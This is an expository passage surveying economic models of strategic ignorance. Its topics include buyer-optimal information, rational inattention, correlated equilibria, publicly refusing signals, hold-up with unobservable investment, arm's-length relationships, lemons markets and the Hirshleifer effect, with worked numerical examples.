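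If the buyer made the product worth 1 to her for certain, the seller would charge 1 and she would get nothing. She does better by choosing the same unit-elastic shape as before, with a highest value of 1 and a lowest value of q. The seller then charges q. *Buyer-Optimal Demand and Monopoly Pricing* (2016), an earlier version of the paper, shows that the buyer gets −q ln q on average. This is largest when q is 1/e, or about 0.37, which is then also each side's payoff. Together the two sides get 0.74 out of a possible 1, so she gives up about a quarter of the total to keep the price down. Roesler and Szentes's buyer gives up none of it, because her ignorance changes the price without changing what the product is worth.

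This method also fails if the seller can't see her choice. Whatever price she expected, she would rather value the product more, so he charges 1 and she gets nothing. (The outcome can be less harsh when raising her value is costly: Krähmer (2024), in *The hold-up problem with flexible unobservable investments*, finds that she keeps a positive payoff if the costs are strictly convex.)

*On the Optimality of Mental Accounting* (2026) shows that a household budget can have a similar effect. A consumer who commits to spending a fixed sum on a type of product spends no more when the price rises, so the seller gains nothing by raising it. She doesn't need to be ignorant of her own valuation, but the seller must believe that she will stick to the budget.

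### When the seller can tell her more

The seller gets 0.20 under the buyer-optimal signal but would get 0.25 if the buyer knew her exact value, so he has good reason to inform her if he can. European Union law gives online shoppers 14 days to withdraw from a purchase, which works as a trial period, and sellers may extend it. Terstiege and Wasser (2018), in *Buyer-Optimal Robust Information Structures*, mention that Amazon offered 30 days, Zalando 100 and IKEA a full year. Sellers may have other motives for generous return policies, but these policies also help customers learn what the product is worth to them.

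Terstiege and Wasser look for signals that the seller has no reason to add to. Since he can always reveal everything, he must get at least 0.25 in the uniform case. The buyer and seller together can get at most 0.5, so the buyer can get at most 0.25, and one signal achieves this. She learns her value exactly if it is above 0.5, but only its distance from 0.25 if it is below 0.5. A distance of 0.20, for example, means that her value is either 0.05 or 0.45, so her estimate is 0.25. The seller charges 0.25 and always makes a sale.

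If the buyer were told only that her value is below 0.5, her estimate would still be 0.25, but the seller could then reveal whether her value is above 0.25. Half of the buyers with values below 0.5 would raise their estimate to 0.375, and by charging that price he would sell 75% of the time and earn 0.28. This doesn't work on a buyer who knows how far her value is from 0.25. For example, if she knows that her value is either 0.15 or 0.35, nothing he reveals will make her pay 0.375. The most he can earn at that price is about 0.243, so he reveals nothing more. Two buyers with the same estimate can therefore differ in how easily a seller can change it, depending on which values they have already ruled out.

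For other distributions of values, the buyer can't always get everything above the seller's full-information profit. Terstiege and Wasser calculate examples in which values cluster near the top of the range. In these, the buyer falls short of that limit by anything from almost nothing to about 8%, and the product sometimes goes unsold. Under mild conditions, though, she can still do strictly better than by learning her exact value. The published version, *Buyer-optimal extensionproof information* (2020), uses the term "extensionproof" for signals that the seller won't add to.

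Many buyers already know something about their own value and can't unlearn it. Chopra and Ely (2026), in *Interim Information Design*, consider a product worth either 0 or 1 to a buyer who has a private estimate from the start. Any further information she gets can depend on that estimate. Suppose her initial estimate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If she learns nothing more, the seller charges 0.50 and she gets 0.125. If she learns everything, the seller charges 1 and she gets nothing. With the best additional signal, she learns more but not everything, and she gets about 0.296 while the seller gets about 0.204, almost exactly the division that Roesler and Szentes found.

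Chopra and Ely also find that a higher price doesn't always leave the buyer worse off. Among efficient outcomes that give both sides the same payoffs, a better-informed buyer faces a higher price and buys less often, but she wastes less money on products that turn out to be worthless.

A buyer can do better still if the seller knows something that she doesn't. Suppose the product is worth 0 or 1 with equal odds, and only the seller knows which. He might give it away in both cases, because she would take any positive price as a sign that it is worthless and refuse to pay. She then gets the full expected value of 0.5. Kartik and Zhong (2023), in *Lemonade from Lemons*, prove that this kind of outcome is possible in general, and that Roesler and Szentes's limits hold whenever the buyer is better informed than the seller. This is a weak basis for a bargaining strategy, because the result depends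 on how she interprets a price that he never charges, and the same information also supports equilibria in which she gets nothing.

### A buyer who finds it costly to pay attention

Sometimes a buyer stays partly ignorant just because attention takes effort, and she can benefit even if the seller doesn't see what she attends to. In *Bargaining with Rational Inattention*, Ravid (2018) studies a seller who knows his product's quality and makes repeated offers until the buyer accepts. The buyer must work to understand both the product and the offers, as a company might with a long merger contract. If she could observe everything perfectly, the seller would charge what the product is worth to her, and she would gain nothing from the trade.

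Ravid shows that the buyer gets a positive payoff because attention takes effort, and that this payoff doesn't disappear as the effort becomes small. When offers come very frequently and the effort approaches zero, she gets half the difference between her average value and her lowest possible value. For a product equally likely to be worth 1 or 3 to her, that is half of 2 − 1, or 0.5.

The buyer does better without knowing the product's quality because the seller can't commit to holding his price. If a buyer with a poor impression of the product turns him down, he is tempted to lower the price. She expects this and is less willing to accept early offers, so he has to start low. Her private impressions affect the bargaining in the same way as a private valuation would. Telling her the quality in advance would also reduce the total gains from trade, because the sale would take longer.

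Ravid's result depends on attention having a small cost. Ravid notes that if attention were free, the buyer would choose to know everything and lose her advantage. In *Learning before Trading*, by contrast, a small cost leaves the buyer worse off than if she knew her exact value. The results differ partly because Ravid's seller already knows the quality, so a fully informed buyer would get nothing from him. In *Learning before Trading*, the seller doesn't know the buyer's value, so a fully informed buyer still gets 0.125.

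In *Ultimatum Bargaining with Rational Inattention*, Ravid (2020) shows that the buyer can gain even when the seller makes only one offer. If attention takes a lot of effort, the two sides never trade. If it takes little effort, the buyer overpays for poor products and underpays for good ones, and comes out ahead on average.

Being inattentive only to the offers is less reliable. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2023) considers a party who responds to repeated offers but sees each one imperfectly. He can get a positive payoff only if the proposer also observes what he saw. Even when both sides know each other's preferences, he must sometimes reject offers he can't see clearly, and he rejects them more often when his view is worse.

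## Refusing signals when others can see the refusal

The buyer in Roesler and Szentes's model designs her own signal. Often, though, someone else decides what information each player gets, and the players can only accept or refuse it. Information design is the study of which signals to give to whom to bring about a desired outcome. The mathematician Robert Aumann showed in 1974 that the best design may leave every player partly ignorant.

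The game of Chicken is a simple illustration. Two drivers head toward each other, and each can yield or keep going. The first driver's payoff comes first:

| | Second driver yields | Second driver keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| First driver yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| First driver keeps going | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

If the drivers choose independently, there are three equilibria. In two of them, one driver keeps going and the other yields. In the third, each driver yields with probability 2/3 and gets an average payoff of 14/3, or about 4.67.

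Now suppose a mediator picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and tells each driver only their own move. A driver who hears "keep going" knows that the other heard "yield", and obeys, earning 7 rather than 6. A driver who hears "yield" knows that the other is equally likely to yield or keep going. Yielding earns (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average and keeping going earns (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5, so this driver obeys too. Each driver earns (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5 on average. This is a correlated equilibrium, in which nobody gains by departing from their instruction if the others follow theirs.

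The mediator can raise the average to 5.25 by picking "both yield" half the time and each of the other two outcomes a quarter of the time. The average can't go higher, because a driver who hears "yield" is then indifferent between obeying and driving on.

Aumann's original example has no mediator. Forges and Ray (2024) describe it in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’* as a game in which each player has a third action and a random draw produces A, B or C. One player learns only whether it was A, and the other only whether it was C. Each player's average payoff is again 5.

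### If a driver sees the other's instruction

Suppose the first driver can see both instructions, and the second knows this. When both are told to yield, she keeps going and gets 7 instead of 6. He still does best to yield whenever he is told to, because he now expects her to keep going. She averages 16/3 (about 5.33), and he averages 11/3 (about 3.67).

If both drivers see both instructions, the mediator can only help them choose among the three ordinary equilibria. Together they then average at most 4.67 each. So each driver would like to peek, even openly, but they both lose if they both do it. Their ignorance isn't strategic in the sense used here, because neither would turn the information down alone. The mediator has to keep the instructions private. (Software could play this role for AI agents.)

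Some schemes work only if the players don't see their own instructions. Forges and Ray describe a game by Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial (1978) whose only equilibrium gives each player 3. A device could instead pick one of three pairs of actions with equal probability. The pairs give the players (3, 3), (7, 2) and (2, 7), so each player gets 4 on average. But a player who learned she was about to get 2 could switch to another action and get 4. Both players therefore have to accept the device before the draw and let it act for them. If one accepts, the other can get at most 8/3 on average by choosing her own action, so it is an equilibrium for both to accept.

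In laboratory experiments, people don't always follow such instructions. Forges and Ray describe an experiment by John Duffy and Nick Feltovich (2010) in which subjects playing Chicken followed about 75% of the recommendations that formed a correlated equilibrium and 53% of those that didn't. Forges and Ray add that it is hard to tell why subjects disobey. Some may misjudge the probabilities, and others may doubt that their partner is rational.

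### A report that a bidder would rather not read

In Taneva and Wiseman's model, players can refuse their own information, whereas Aumann's players always receive it. A designer first commits to a rule for what signal each player will get in each state of the world. The players then simultaneously choose whether to look at their signals or ignore them. Everyone sees these choices, which cannot be reversed, before the players act.

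In their main example, a government agency wants to buy internet connectivity but doesn't know which of two equally likely solutions it needs. It can publish a report on its operations from which bidders could work this out. A small firm can invest in one of the solutions before the auction, which lets it bid low, or not invest and bid high. A large firm doesn't invest and simply bids high or low. The small firm's payoff comes first:

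| | Large firm bids high | Large firm bids low |
|---|---|---|
| Small firm invests in the right solution | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Small firm doesn't invest | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Small firm invests in the wrong solution | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |

If both firms read the report, the small firm invests in the right solution, because this earns it 1 more than not investing, whatever the large firm bids. The large firm therefore bids low, and each firm gets 1. The agency gets low bids and the right solution, which Taneva and Wiseman count as a payoff of 1.

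If the small firm visibly doesn't read the report, it can only guess whether to invest. Investing would earn it 0.5 less on average than not investing, whatever the large firm bids. The large firm can work this out, so it bids high. Both firms then get 2 and the agency gets 0. Taneva and Wiseman suggest that the small firm could prove its ignorance by submitting its bid before or immediately after the report comes out.

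The small firm needs to prove its ignorance because it would gain from reading the report in secret. If the large firm bid high because it believed the small firm was ignorant, but the small firm had secretly read the report, the small firm would invest in the right solution and get 3.

The agency can recover part of its loss by publishing less. The small firm can always get 2 by refusing to read, so reading must give it at least 2 on average. Suppose the agency tells the small firm the right solution 80% of the time and nothing otherwise. It advises the large firm to bid low in half of the cases where the small firm is informed, and to bid high in all other cases. The small firm then averages 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 2, so it is willing to read. When the large firm is told to bid high, there is a 2/3 chance that its rival has invested, which makes it indifferent between the two bids.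 The agency gets what it wants 40% of the time, the most it can achieve with the payoffs in the table.

### What a designer can still achieve

Taneva and Wiseman use the term "Look constraints" for the new requirements that each player expect to do at least as well by looking as by publicly refusing. Their main theorem shows that a designer can bring about an outcome through some choice of signals exactly when a mediator could reach it by recommending first whether to look and then how to act, with every player willing to follow the recommendations at each stage. Players must be willing to follow the action recommendations even after someone has unexpectedly refused to look. The mediator can't coordinate players' choices to look or ignore, or coordinate the actions of players who ignore their signals with anything else.

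If players had to look at their signals, the designer would only need to recommend one action to each. When players can refuse and others can see the refusal, each player may need a list of actions, one for every combination of the others' choices to look or ignore. The list can contain information that the player uses only if someone refuses.

In one of Taneva and Wiseman's examples, the designer wants the first player to match his action to the state of the world and the second player to take the same action in both states. If both do so, each gets 1. The designer tells both players the state, even though the second player's intended action doesn't depend on it. If she didn't know the state, the first player could publicly ignore his signal, which would change her best reply and give them both 1.5. Because she knows it, she can respond to a refusal with a different action in each state,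 which limits his payoff to 1.

The designer has to offer this information at the start. If the designer offered it only after the first player had refused, the second player would refuse it too, because she would get 0.5 by using it but 1.5 if both players stayed ignorant. The designer's payoff would then fall from 1 to 0.

Even when she has the information from the start, the deterrent is weaker than it looks, because the outcome that gives both players 1.5 is still an equilibrium after a refusal, and both prefer it. Taneva and Wiseman assume that a player who refuses ends up in the equilibrium that is worst for that player. A player who expected a better one would refuse more often than the model predicts. The procurement example doesn't have this problem, because the small firm's refusal leaves only one equilibrium.

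Another way to discourage refusal is to send the information through the player who wants to refuse it. In another example, both players get 2 if they both know the state. If the first player publicly ignores his signal while the second knows the state, his ignorance commits him to a cautious action, her best reply favours him, and he gets 3. The designer therefore tells only him and lets him pass the information on. If he refuses the signal, neither player knows the state and he gets 0, so he looks and tells her, and both get 2. If players could not refuse signals, communication between them could never help a designer, who could tell everyone directly what they needed to know.

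A designer sometimes does best if a player ignores their signal some of the time. In one game, only a partner known to be completely uninformed can deter the first player from refusing his signal, but the partner needs information to do what the designer wants. Suppose the partner looks at her signal half the time, and the first player can see whether she does. If he refuses his own signal, he gets 2 when she has looked and 0 when she hasn't, for an average of 1, the same as he gets by looking. The designer gets 0.75, compared with at most 0.5 if both players always look. Sending the partner an empty message half the time wouldn't work, because a first player who refused his signal couldn't tell that hers was empty.

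### Traders who won't listen and firms that won't look

Public refusal can also force a designer to reveal more than it would like. Suppose a central bank wants to prevent a successful attack on its currency, which is equally likely to be weak or strong. One trader can bring down a weak currency, but a strong one falls only if at least two attack. A lone attacker loses 1 if the currency is strong and gains 2 if it is weak, provided there are other traders who could have joined. If everyone attacks, each gains 1 against a strong currency and x against a weak one, where x is at least 1.

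If the traders had to listen, the bank would announce "don't attack" whenever the currency was strong and half the time when it was weak. After this announcement, the currency is strong with probability 2/3, so a lone attacker would expect a payoff of (1/3) × 2 − (2/3) × 1 = 0 and would be willing to hold back. The bank would prevent a successful attack 75% of the time.

But a trader who visibly refuses to listen will attack whatever the bank announces, because that is her best choice without information. The others then join her. If x is above 1, no announcement policy can stop this, and the bank's success rate falls to zero. If x is exactly 1, the bank can still succeed half the time by always revealing the truth. When the currency is strong, the traders who listened know it and can hold back. The trader who refused to listen would then attack alone, so she no longer gains by refusing.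 The bank has to reveal information that it would have withheld if nobody could refuse.

Taneva and Wiseman also find that the best design can be asymmetric even when the situation is symmetric. In their example, two firms each choose between projects E and F. Only one project can succeed, and each is equally likely to be the right one. If both firms choose the right project, each gets 2, and a firm that chooses it alone gets 1. The designer wants both firms to choose the wrong project.

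If the firms had to look at the recommendation, the designer would recommend the same project to both and make it the wrong one 2/3 of the time. The firms would be only just willing to follow, for the sake of matching each other, and each would get an average payoff of 2/3. A firm that publicly ignores the recommendation gets 5/6. It gives up the chance to coordinate, but its rival no longer has a reason to follow bad advice and picks the project more likely to succeed.

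The designer's best response is to recommend the wrong project about 79% of the time when E is right but only 42% of the time when F is right. A firm that refuses to look then chooses F about 73% of the time. Its rival is therefore willing to match it by choosing F, even when E is more likely to succeed, and a firm no longer gains by refusing. The designer succeeds about 61% of the time instead of 67%, and each firm's payoff rises from 0.67 to 0.79. Treating the two projects alike would give the designer less.

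### When everyone can refuse and everyone loses

The option to refuse helps the firms in these examples, but it can also hurt every player. Taneva and Wiseman construct a game in which the designer wants to maximise the players' total payoff and would do so by telling both of them the state. Given that information, their choices to look or ignore lead to these payoffs:

| | Second player looks | Second player ignores |
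|---|---|---|
| First player looks | 1.11, 1.11 | 0.14, 1.12 |
| First player ignores | 1.12, 0.14 | 0.15, 0.15 |

Ignoring the signal raises a player's own payoff by 0.01, whatever the other player does, and lowers the other's by 0.97. Both therefore ignore it, and each gets 0.15 instead of 1.11. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by doing something that leaves both worse off if both do it. Other signals might give the players more than 0.15, but none can give them both 1.11, because both would have to know the state. Taneva and Wiseman point out that an agreement to gather information can fail for the same reason, even if everyone would benefit from keeping it.

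All of these results require refusals to be visible to others and irreversible. Taneva and Wiseman mention online meetings as a setting that fits if invitees can see who joined. Another setting is the US Forest Service's timber auctions, where bidders may inspect parts of a tract before bidding. An inspection is fairly easy to observe, but a bidder who visibly stays away might still get the information from someone else.

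### Seeing only part of what the other side does

Seeing a signal less clearly is often better than refusing it completely. *Bayesian Elicitation* (Whitmeyer, 2020) studies a decision-maker who chooses in advance how clearly she will see another person's action. The other person knows something she doesn't, and his action may reveal it. If she sees his action less clearly, he has less reason to disguise what he knows.

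In Whitmeyer's example, a chief operations officer must decide whether to close a branch, which is viable with probability 2/3. She gets 1 for keeping a viable branch open or closing a nonviable one, and 0 otherwise. The branch manager knows whether the branch is viable and decides whether to invest in new equipment. He gains 1 if he invests in a viable branch or doesn't invest in a nonviable one, and gains 2 if the branch stays open, viable or not.

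If she sees the manager's investment decision, she learns nothing from it. A manager of a nonviable branch would copy whatever decision kept viable branches open, so managers of viable and nonviable branches make the same choice. She keeps the branch open and is right 2/3 of the time. If she sees nothing, he invests only when the branch is viable, but she can't use this because she doesn't see whether he invested. She is again right 2/3 of the time.

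The officer does better by having a neutral middle manager report to her. If the branch manager invests, the report is always "fine". If he doesn't, it is "fine" half the time and "bad" half the time. The manager of a nonviable branch now gets 2 if he invests, since the branch stays open. If he doesn't invest, he gets 3 or 1 with equal odds, which also averages 2, so he is willing to make the honest choice. After "bad", the officer knows that the branch is nonviable and closes it. After "fine", the branch is viable with probability 4/5, and she keeps it open. She now makes the right decision 5/6 of the time.

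She could get the same result with full information if she could commit to closing the branch only half the time when the manager doesn't invest. But once she saw that he hadn't invested, she would know the branch was nonviable and want to close it every time. With the vaguer report, she never wants to depart from the plan.

Whitmeyer proves that this equivalence holds for any number of states and messages, under two conditions. The decision-maker must have at most two actions, and she must care about the other person's message only for the information in it. Her best choice of what to see then gives her as much as the best binding promise about how she will respond to each message. (The comparison assumes that the two sides play the equilibrium that is best for her.)

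A short argument shows why the conditions matter. Her best binding plan can be turned into a recommendation, "open" or "close". If she would rather keep the branch open after hearing "close", then with only two actions, overruling that recommendation means keeping the branch open every time. Because she doesn't care about the message itself, her payoff from doing so can't depend on how the manager would react, so always keeping the branch open would be better for her than the plan. But she could have bound herself to always keep it open, so the original plan wasn't the best. With three actions, overruling one recommendation needn't produce a constant action, and the argument fails. Whitmeyer gives further conditions under which the result extends to two-action games where the decision-maker does care about the message.

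The officer still needs a way to commit herself not to seek more information. Once the branch manager is making honest choices, the officer could make the right decision every time by phoning the branch to ask whether it has invested. But if he expected the call, he would go back to disguising a nonviable branch. The vaguer report therefore removes the need for a promise about closures, but the officer must be unable to bypass the middle manager, and the branch manager must know that she can't.

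Whitmeyer also finds that, even with two actions, advance information can hurt a decision-maker who sees messages perfectly, because it changes what the other person is willing to reveal. If she can adjust how clearly she sees the messages, advance information never hurts her in games that meet the two conditions.

### Do people refuse to learn which game they are in?

Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025), in *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, tested public refusal in the laboratory. They showed pairs of subjects two games and let each subject choose, at no cost, whether to learn which one they would play. Each subject learned the other's choice before the game began. In one treatment both games were of common interest, in another both were of conflicting interest, and in a third there was one of each.

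Subjects recognised that forgoing the information could lead the other player to cooperate more, and their tendency to forgo it fitted the predictions for rational players. Using several treatments is more informative than using a single game because it helps distinguish strategic players, who should refuse information only where having it would provoke a worse response, from people who find information tiresome and might refuse it in every treatment.

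Poulsen and Roos's subjects needed many rounds to learn to avoid seeing a demand. People therefore probably can't be relied on to see the advantage at once in every setting, but because the two tasks differ, this doesn't show that one kind of ignorance is generally easier to understand. The journal version of their study, *Do people make strategic commitments?* (2010), also reports only weak evidence that the physical timing of moves matters.

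## Staying uninformed about investments, excuses and quality

The hold-up problem can stop people from investing in a business relationship even when both sides would gain. One suggested remedy is for the side with more bargaining power not to see what the other has spent.

Suppose a good is worth 10 to a buyer, and she can spend 4 beforehand to make it worth 20. For example, a manufacturer might redesign its production line around a supplier's part. The good costs the seller nothing, and he makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If she invests and they trade, the total gain is 20 − 4 = 16. But if he sees that she has invested, he charges 20 and she loses her 4. So she doesn't invest, he charges 10, and the total gain is only 10, all of which goes to him.

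Now suppose he can't see whether she invested. If he were sure she had, he would charge 20, and she would regret investing. If he were sure she hadn't, he would charge 10, and she would wish she had. So in equilibrium both must be unpredictable. She invests half the time, which makes him indifferent between the two prices, because charging 20 earns him 0.5 × 20 = 10 on average. He charges 10 with probability 0.4, which makes her indifferent about investing, because she spends 4 for a 40% chance of gaining 10.

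The total gain is still 10. Her investments add 0.5 × 6 = 3 on average, but when she hasn't invested, he asks too much 60% of the time, so they don't trade, which loses 0.5 × 0.6 × 10 = 3. In Krähmer's general version of this example, the gain from investing and the loss from missed trades always cancel if the cost of investing is linear, meaning that doubling the chance of investing doubles the expected cost.

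They don't cancel if the cost rises more steeply. Say the buyer chooses the probability f that her improvement succeeds, and this costs her 4f + 6f². If the seller charges 10, she stops at f = 0.5, where a slightly higher chance would cost as much as it brings in. He is then willing to charge 10 every time, so no trade fails. The total gain is 11.5, the highest possible at these costs, and she keeps 1.5 of it. Investing costs more than before, but the outcome is better because the rising cost stops her from investing so much that he would raise the price. Krähmer finds that the problem can't be fully solved if a safe improvement is cheaper than a gamble with the same average result. At a low price, the buyer would then aim for a guaranteed value, and the seller would charge exactly that.

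### When the seller can make another offer

A seller who can make only one offer can stick to a price of 20. If he can make another, he has reason to lower the price after a refusal, because the refusal suggests that the good is worth only 10 to the buyer. Gul (2001), in *Unobservable Investment and the Hold-Up Problem*, shows that if the seller makes all the offers and can make them in quick succession, the buyer invests efficiently and the seller gets the whole surplus.

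The reasoning is related to Ronald Coase's conjecture that a monopolist who can keep cutting the price soon has to sell cheaply, because customers wait for the cuts. If there were a fixed chance, say one in ten, that the buyer hadn't invested, very rapid offers would bring the price down to about 10 almost at once. A buyer who had invested would wait for this and come out about 6 ahead, so she would always want to invest. The chance that she hasn't invested must therefore shrink toward zero as the offers speed up. It still puts some pressure on the seller to lower his price, but less as it shrinks, and he ends up getting about 16 on average. The buyer still gets nothing after paying for her investment.

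The seller therefore gains 6 by being unable to see the investment, and would turn down a free look if the buyer knew about it.

### Inspecting some of the time

With a single offer, the seller does best to be partly informed. *Information and bargaining in the hold‐up problem* (Lau, 2008) models a seller who sees the buyer's investment with a known probability and otherwise learns nothing. Suppose he sees it 60% of the time in the example above. A buyer who invests then pays 20 if he sees it and 10 if he doesn't, so she again spends 4 for a 40% chance of gaining 10. The risk of discovery is now enough to keep her from always investing, so he can always charge 10 when he has seen nothing. Every trade goes through, she still invests half the time, and the total gain is 13. If he saw more than 60%, she would never invest and the total would fall back to 10. (At exactly 60% she would be equally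 happy to invest less often, so he should look slightly less often than that.) Lau finds that complete ignorance is best when bargaining is repeated, which fits Gul's result.

The seller gets all of the extra 3, but only if the buyer can rely on the limit. Once he expects her to invest half the time, he could earn 15 by secretly looking every time. If she suspected this, she wouldn't invest, and he would earn only 10 again.

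A contract can limit what one party learns about the other. *Information control in the hold-up problem* (Nguyen and Tan, 2019) describes a manufacturer and a supplier who can't write a contract about the supplier's investment, but can agree on how often the manufacturer may inspect the supplier's facilities and which parts it may see. The paper distinguishes two kinds of ignorance. A buyer invests because the seller sometimes fails to notice that the good is worth more to her, and only this kind has to be preserved for her to invest. The other kind, where the seller fails to notice that the good isn't worth more to her, causes trades to fail.

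An inspection that finds 60% of investments and never raises a false alarm uses this. The result is "nothing found" for every buyer who hasn't invested and for 40% of those who have. Because this group includes all the non-investors, it can include more hidden investors before the seller would rather charge everyone in it 20. The buyer can then invest 5/7 of the time (about 71%), which raises the total gain to about 14.3. No other inspection scheme does better with these numbers.

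| What the seller learns | Buyer invests | Seller expects | Buyer expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether she invested, every time | Never | 10 | 0 |
| Nothing | 50% | 10 | 0 |
| Whether she invested, 60% of the time | 50% | 13 | 0 |
| Proof of 60% of investments, no false alarms | 71% | 14.3 | 0 |

A buyer can also invest too little when the seller sees her investment, because she holds back to keep the price down, as in Condorelli and Szentes's model. Hermalin and Katz's *Information and the Hold-Up Problem* (2009) gives conditions under which letting the seller see the investment harms the seller, benefits the buyer, and reduces both investment and total surplus. It also gives conditions under which investment and welfare rise when the seller can see the investment, so whether hiding it helps depends on how the investment affects the buyer's value.

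Parties who can write good contracts in advance may not need to worry about the hold-up problem. *Contractual Solutions to the Hold-Up Problem* (Rogerson, 1992) shows that fully efficient solutions exist under several assumptions about who knows what.

### Knowing what an investment costs the buyer

A seller who can't observe an investment may still be able to predict it. A software company, for instance, might guess from a customer's usage data how hard she would find it to move all her work onto its platform. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *Profiling and Hold-up Risk*, study a seller who gets a private signal of what investing would cost the buyer. Suppose that in the example the cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 6. Their formulas then give these payoffs:

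| What the seller learns about her cost | Seller expects | Buyer expects |
|---|---|---|
| The exact cost | 10 | 0 |
| Nothing | 10 | 0.50 |
| The signal that is best for the seller | 12.36 | 0 |
| The signal that is best for the buyer | 10 | 1.00 |

The seller earns no more by knowing the exact cost than by knowing nothing. If he could infer from the cost that a buyer was going to invest, he would charge her 20, and she wouldn't invest. Buyers at every cost therefore invest half the time, so knowing the cost doesn't help him work out whether a buyer has invested.

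The seller does better with an imprecise signal, so he may choose to limit the data he collects. But the signal he would choose leaves every buyer with no surplus, which is worse for buyers than if he had no data. So a company that promises to collect less data than it could isn't necessarily protecting its customers.

Complete ignorance isn't best for buyers either. A buyer with a high cost doesn't invest and gets nothing whatever the price, so she loses nothing if the seller recognises her. The more reliably he recognises such buyers, the more willing he is to charge 10 when a signal suggests a high cost. The signal can then misclassify more of the low-cost buyers who did invest, and those buyers keep their gains because they are charged only 10.

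### Hidden investments in the laboratory

Gul suggested that controlling who learns what, through audits, disclosure rules or privacy rights, might work as well as changing who has the bargaining power. Randolph Sloof and two colleagues tested the idea in *Does making specific investments unobservable boost investment incentives?* (2007). One subject could invest, and another decided how to divide the proceeds. Purely selfish subjects would be expected never to invest if the investment was visible, but to invest some of the time if it was hidden.

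Hiding the investment increased it only when investing was expensive. When investing was cheap, many subjects could already expect a partner who saw the investment to repay them out of fairness. A partner can't reward an investment he can't see, so secrecy removed this reason to invest while adding another. The theory therefore works best between strangers who expect little fairness from each other.

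Sloof (2008), in *Price-setting power vs. private information*, tested a different secret with 160 students in Amsterdam. A seller had an alternative buyer who would pay either 0 or 4,000, with equal odds. An investment of I, from 0 to 80, cost I² and made the good worth 4,000 + 100 × I to the main buyer. If the main buyer set the price and knew what the alternative buyer would pay, she would match it, so the seller had no reason to invest. If she didn't know, an investment of at least 40 would make the trade too valuable to risk losing, and she would always offer 4,000. The seller would then gain 2,000 on average for a cost of 1,600, so theory predicts an investment of 40. When the main buyer invested instead, theory predicts that not knowing the alternative buyer's offer would cut her investment from 50 to 25.

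In fact, private information had no effect on either side's investment, but people invested more when they could set the price themselves. Sloof also describes an experiment by Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson (2005) in which keeping the cost of an investment private did not significantly change how often people invested. These results suggest that secrecy is a weak substitute for bargaining power, at least among students who care about fair shares.

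### Excuses that nobody can check

Investors lose their returns when the other side knows too much about their successes. Knowing too much about failures can also be harmful. *Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer, 1995) shows that an employer's or customer's threats become less credible when it can learn about someone's performance more easily, so that person may make less effort.

Suppose a firm tries out a new supplier. Half of all suppliers are competent, and each knows whether he is. An incompetent supplier always fails, while a competent one succeeds 80% of the time if he works hard and 40% if he doesn't. Hard work costs him 3, and a second contract is worth 10 to him.

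If the firm can't find out why a job failed, it replaces every supplier who fails. The threat is credible because, when competent suppliers work hard, only one in six suppliers who fail is competent, compared with half of the possible replacements. A competent supplier works hard because doing so raises his chance of a second contract by 40 percentage points, which is worth 4 to him.

Now suppose the firm can easily find out whether a supplier who failed is competent. It will keep him if he is, since he is better than a random replacement. Competent suppliers can then expect a second contract whether they succeed or fail, so they stop working hard.

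The ignorant firm drops a fifth of the competent suppliers because they had bad luck. It has a competent supplier for the second contract 70% of the time, compared with 75% if it investigates. If no supplier works hard on the second contract because there is no third, the ignorant firm averages 0.40 successes on the first contract and 0.28 on the second, a total of 0.68. The firm that investigates averages 0.20 and 0.30, a total of 0.50. Ignorance is better overall unless the second contract matters more than ten times as much as the first.

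But once a supplier has failed, the firm would like to hear his excuse, because he has already done the work and checking might save a good supplier. To keep itself from checking, the firm needs the facts to be hard to get. This may be a reason to buy from an independent company instead of a division whose records it can open at any time. A later paper, *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard* (Crémer, 2009), shows that cutting the flow of information can also give someone stronger incentives to reveal what he privately knows, even when effort isn't the issue.

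### Cars that nobody can tell apart

Trade can also benefit when both sides are ignorant, rather than only one. George Akerlof's 1970 article *The Market for "Lemons"* gave the standard explanation of how a used-car market can fail when only sellers know the cars' quality. Suppose half the cars are worth 1,000 to their owners and 1,200 to buyers, and the other half are worth 2,000 to their owners and 2,400 to buyers.

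If nobody can tell the good cars from the bad, an owner values his car at 1,500 on average and a buyer values it at 1,800. They can agree on any price in between, so every car sells and the average gain is 300. If only the owners can tell, those with good cars won't sell for less than 2,000. Buyers won't pay that much for a random car, which is worth 1,800 to them on average, so only the bad cars sell. Half the cars then bring a gain of 200 each, which averages 100 across all cars. If everyone can tell, good and bad cars sell at different prices and the average gain is 300 again. The loss occurs because owners know more than buyers, so it disappears if both sides know the quality or if neither does.

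An owner might therefore refuse a free inspection. Suppose he sets the price. If the buyer can see that he doesn't know his car's quality, he charges 1,800 and gains 300 on average. If the buyer knows that he has had a private inspection, he can sell only a bad car, for 1,200, and gains 100 on average. He gains most from an inspection that the buyer doesn't suspect, because he can still charge 1,800 but keep the car if it is good. He then gains 800 if it is bad, or 400 on average. So the buyer has to be able to check that the owner hasn't had the car inspected, as in the card game.

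### Learning about a risk before insuring it

Even information that everyone shares can do harm if it arrives too early. Jack Hirshleifer made this point in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971), and economists now call it the Hirshleifer effect. Suppose one person in ten will develop an illness that costs 50,000 to treat, and nobody knows who. An insurer can cover everyone for 5,000 each, if we ignore its own expenses.

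If nobody has bought insurance yet when a test publicly identifies who will fall ill, the insurer will charge those people 50,000, and nobody else will need cover. The average cost per person is still 5,000, but before the test each person faces a one-in-ten chance of a 50,000 bill instead of a certain payment of 5,000. Most people would much prefer the certain payment. The test doesn't cause this harm if people buy insurance first. Even if they haven't, it may be worth taking if early warning helps to prevent or treat the illness.

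Genetic testing raises the problem in practice. If insurers can see the results, someone may turn down a medically useful test to keep her insurance affordable. Her ignorance is strategic if she would take the test knowing that no insurer could find out. But if insurers can't see the results, people who learn that they are at high risk can buy extra cover at the ordinary price, while people with good results buy less. Premiums then rise, which may drive out more low-risk customers, much as the good cars left the market.

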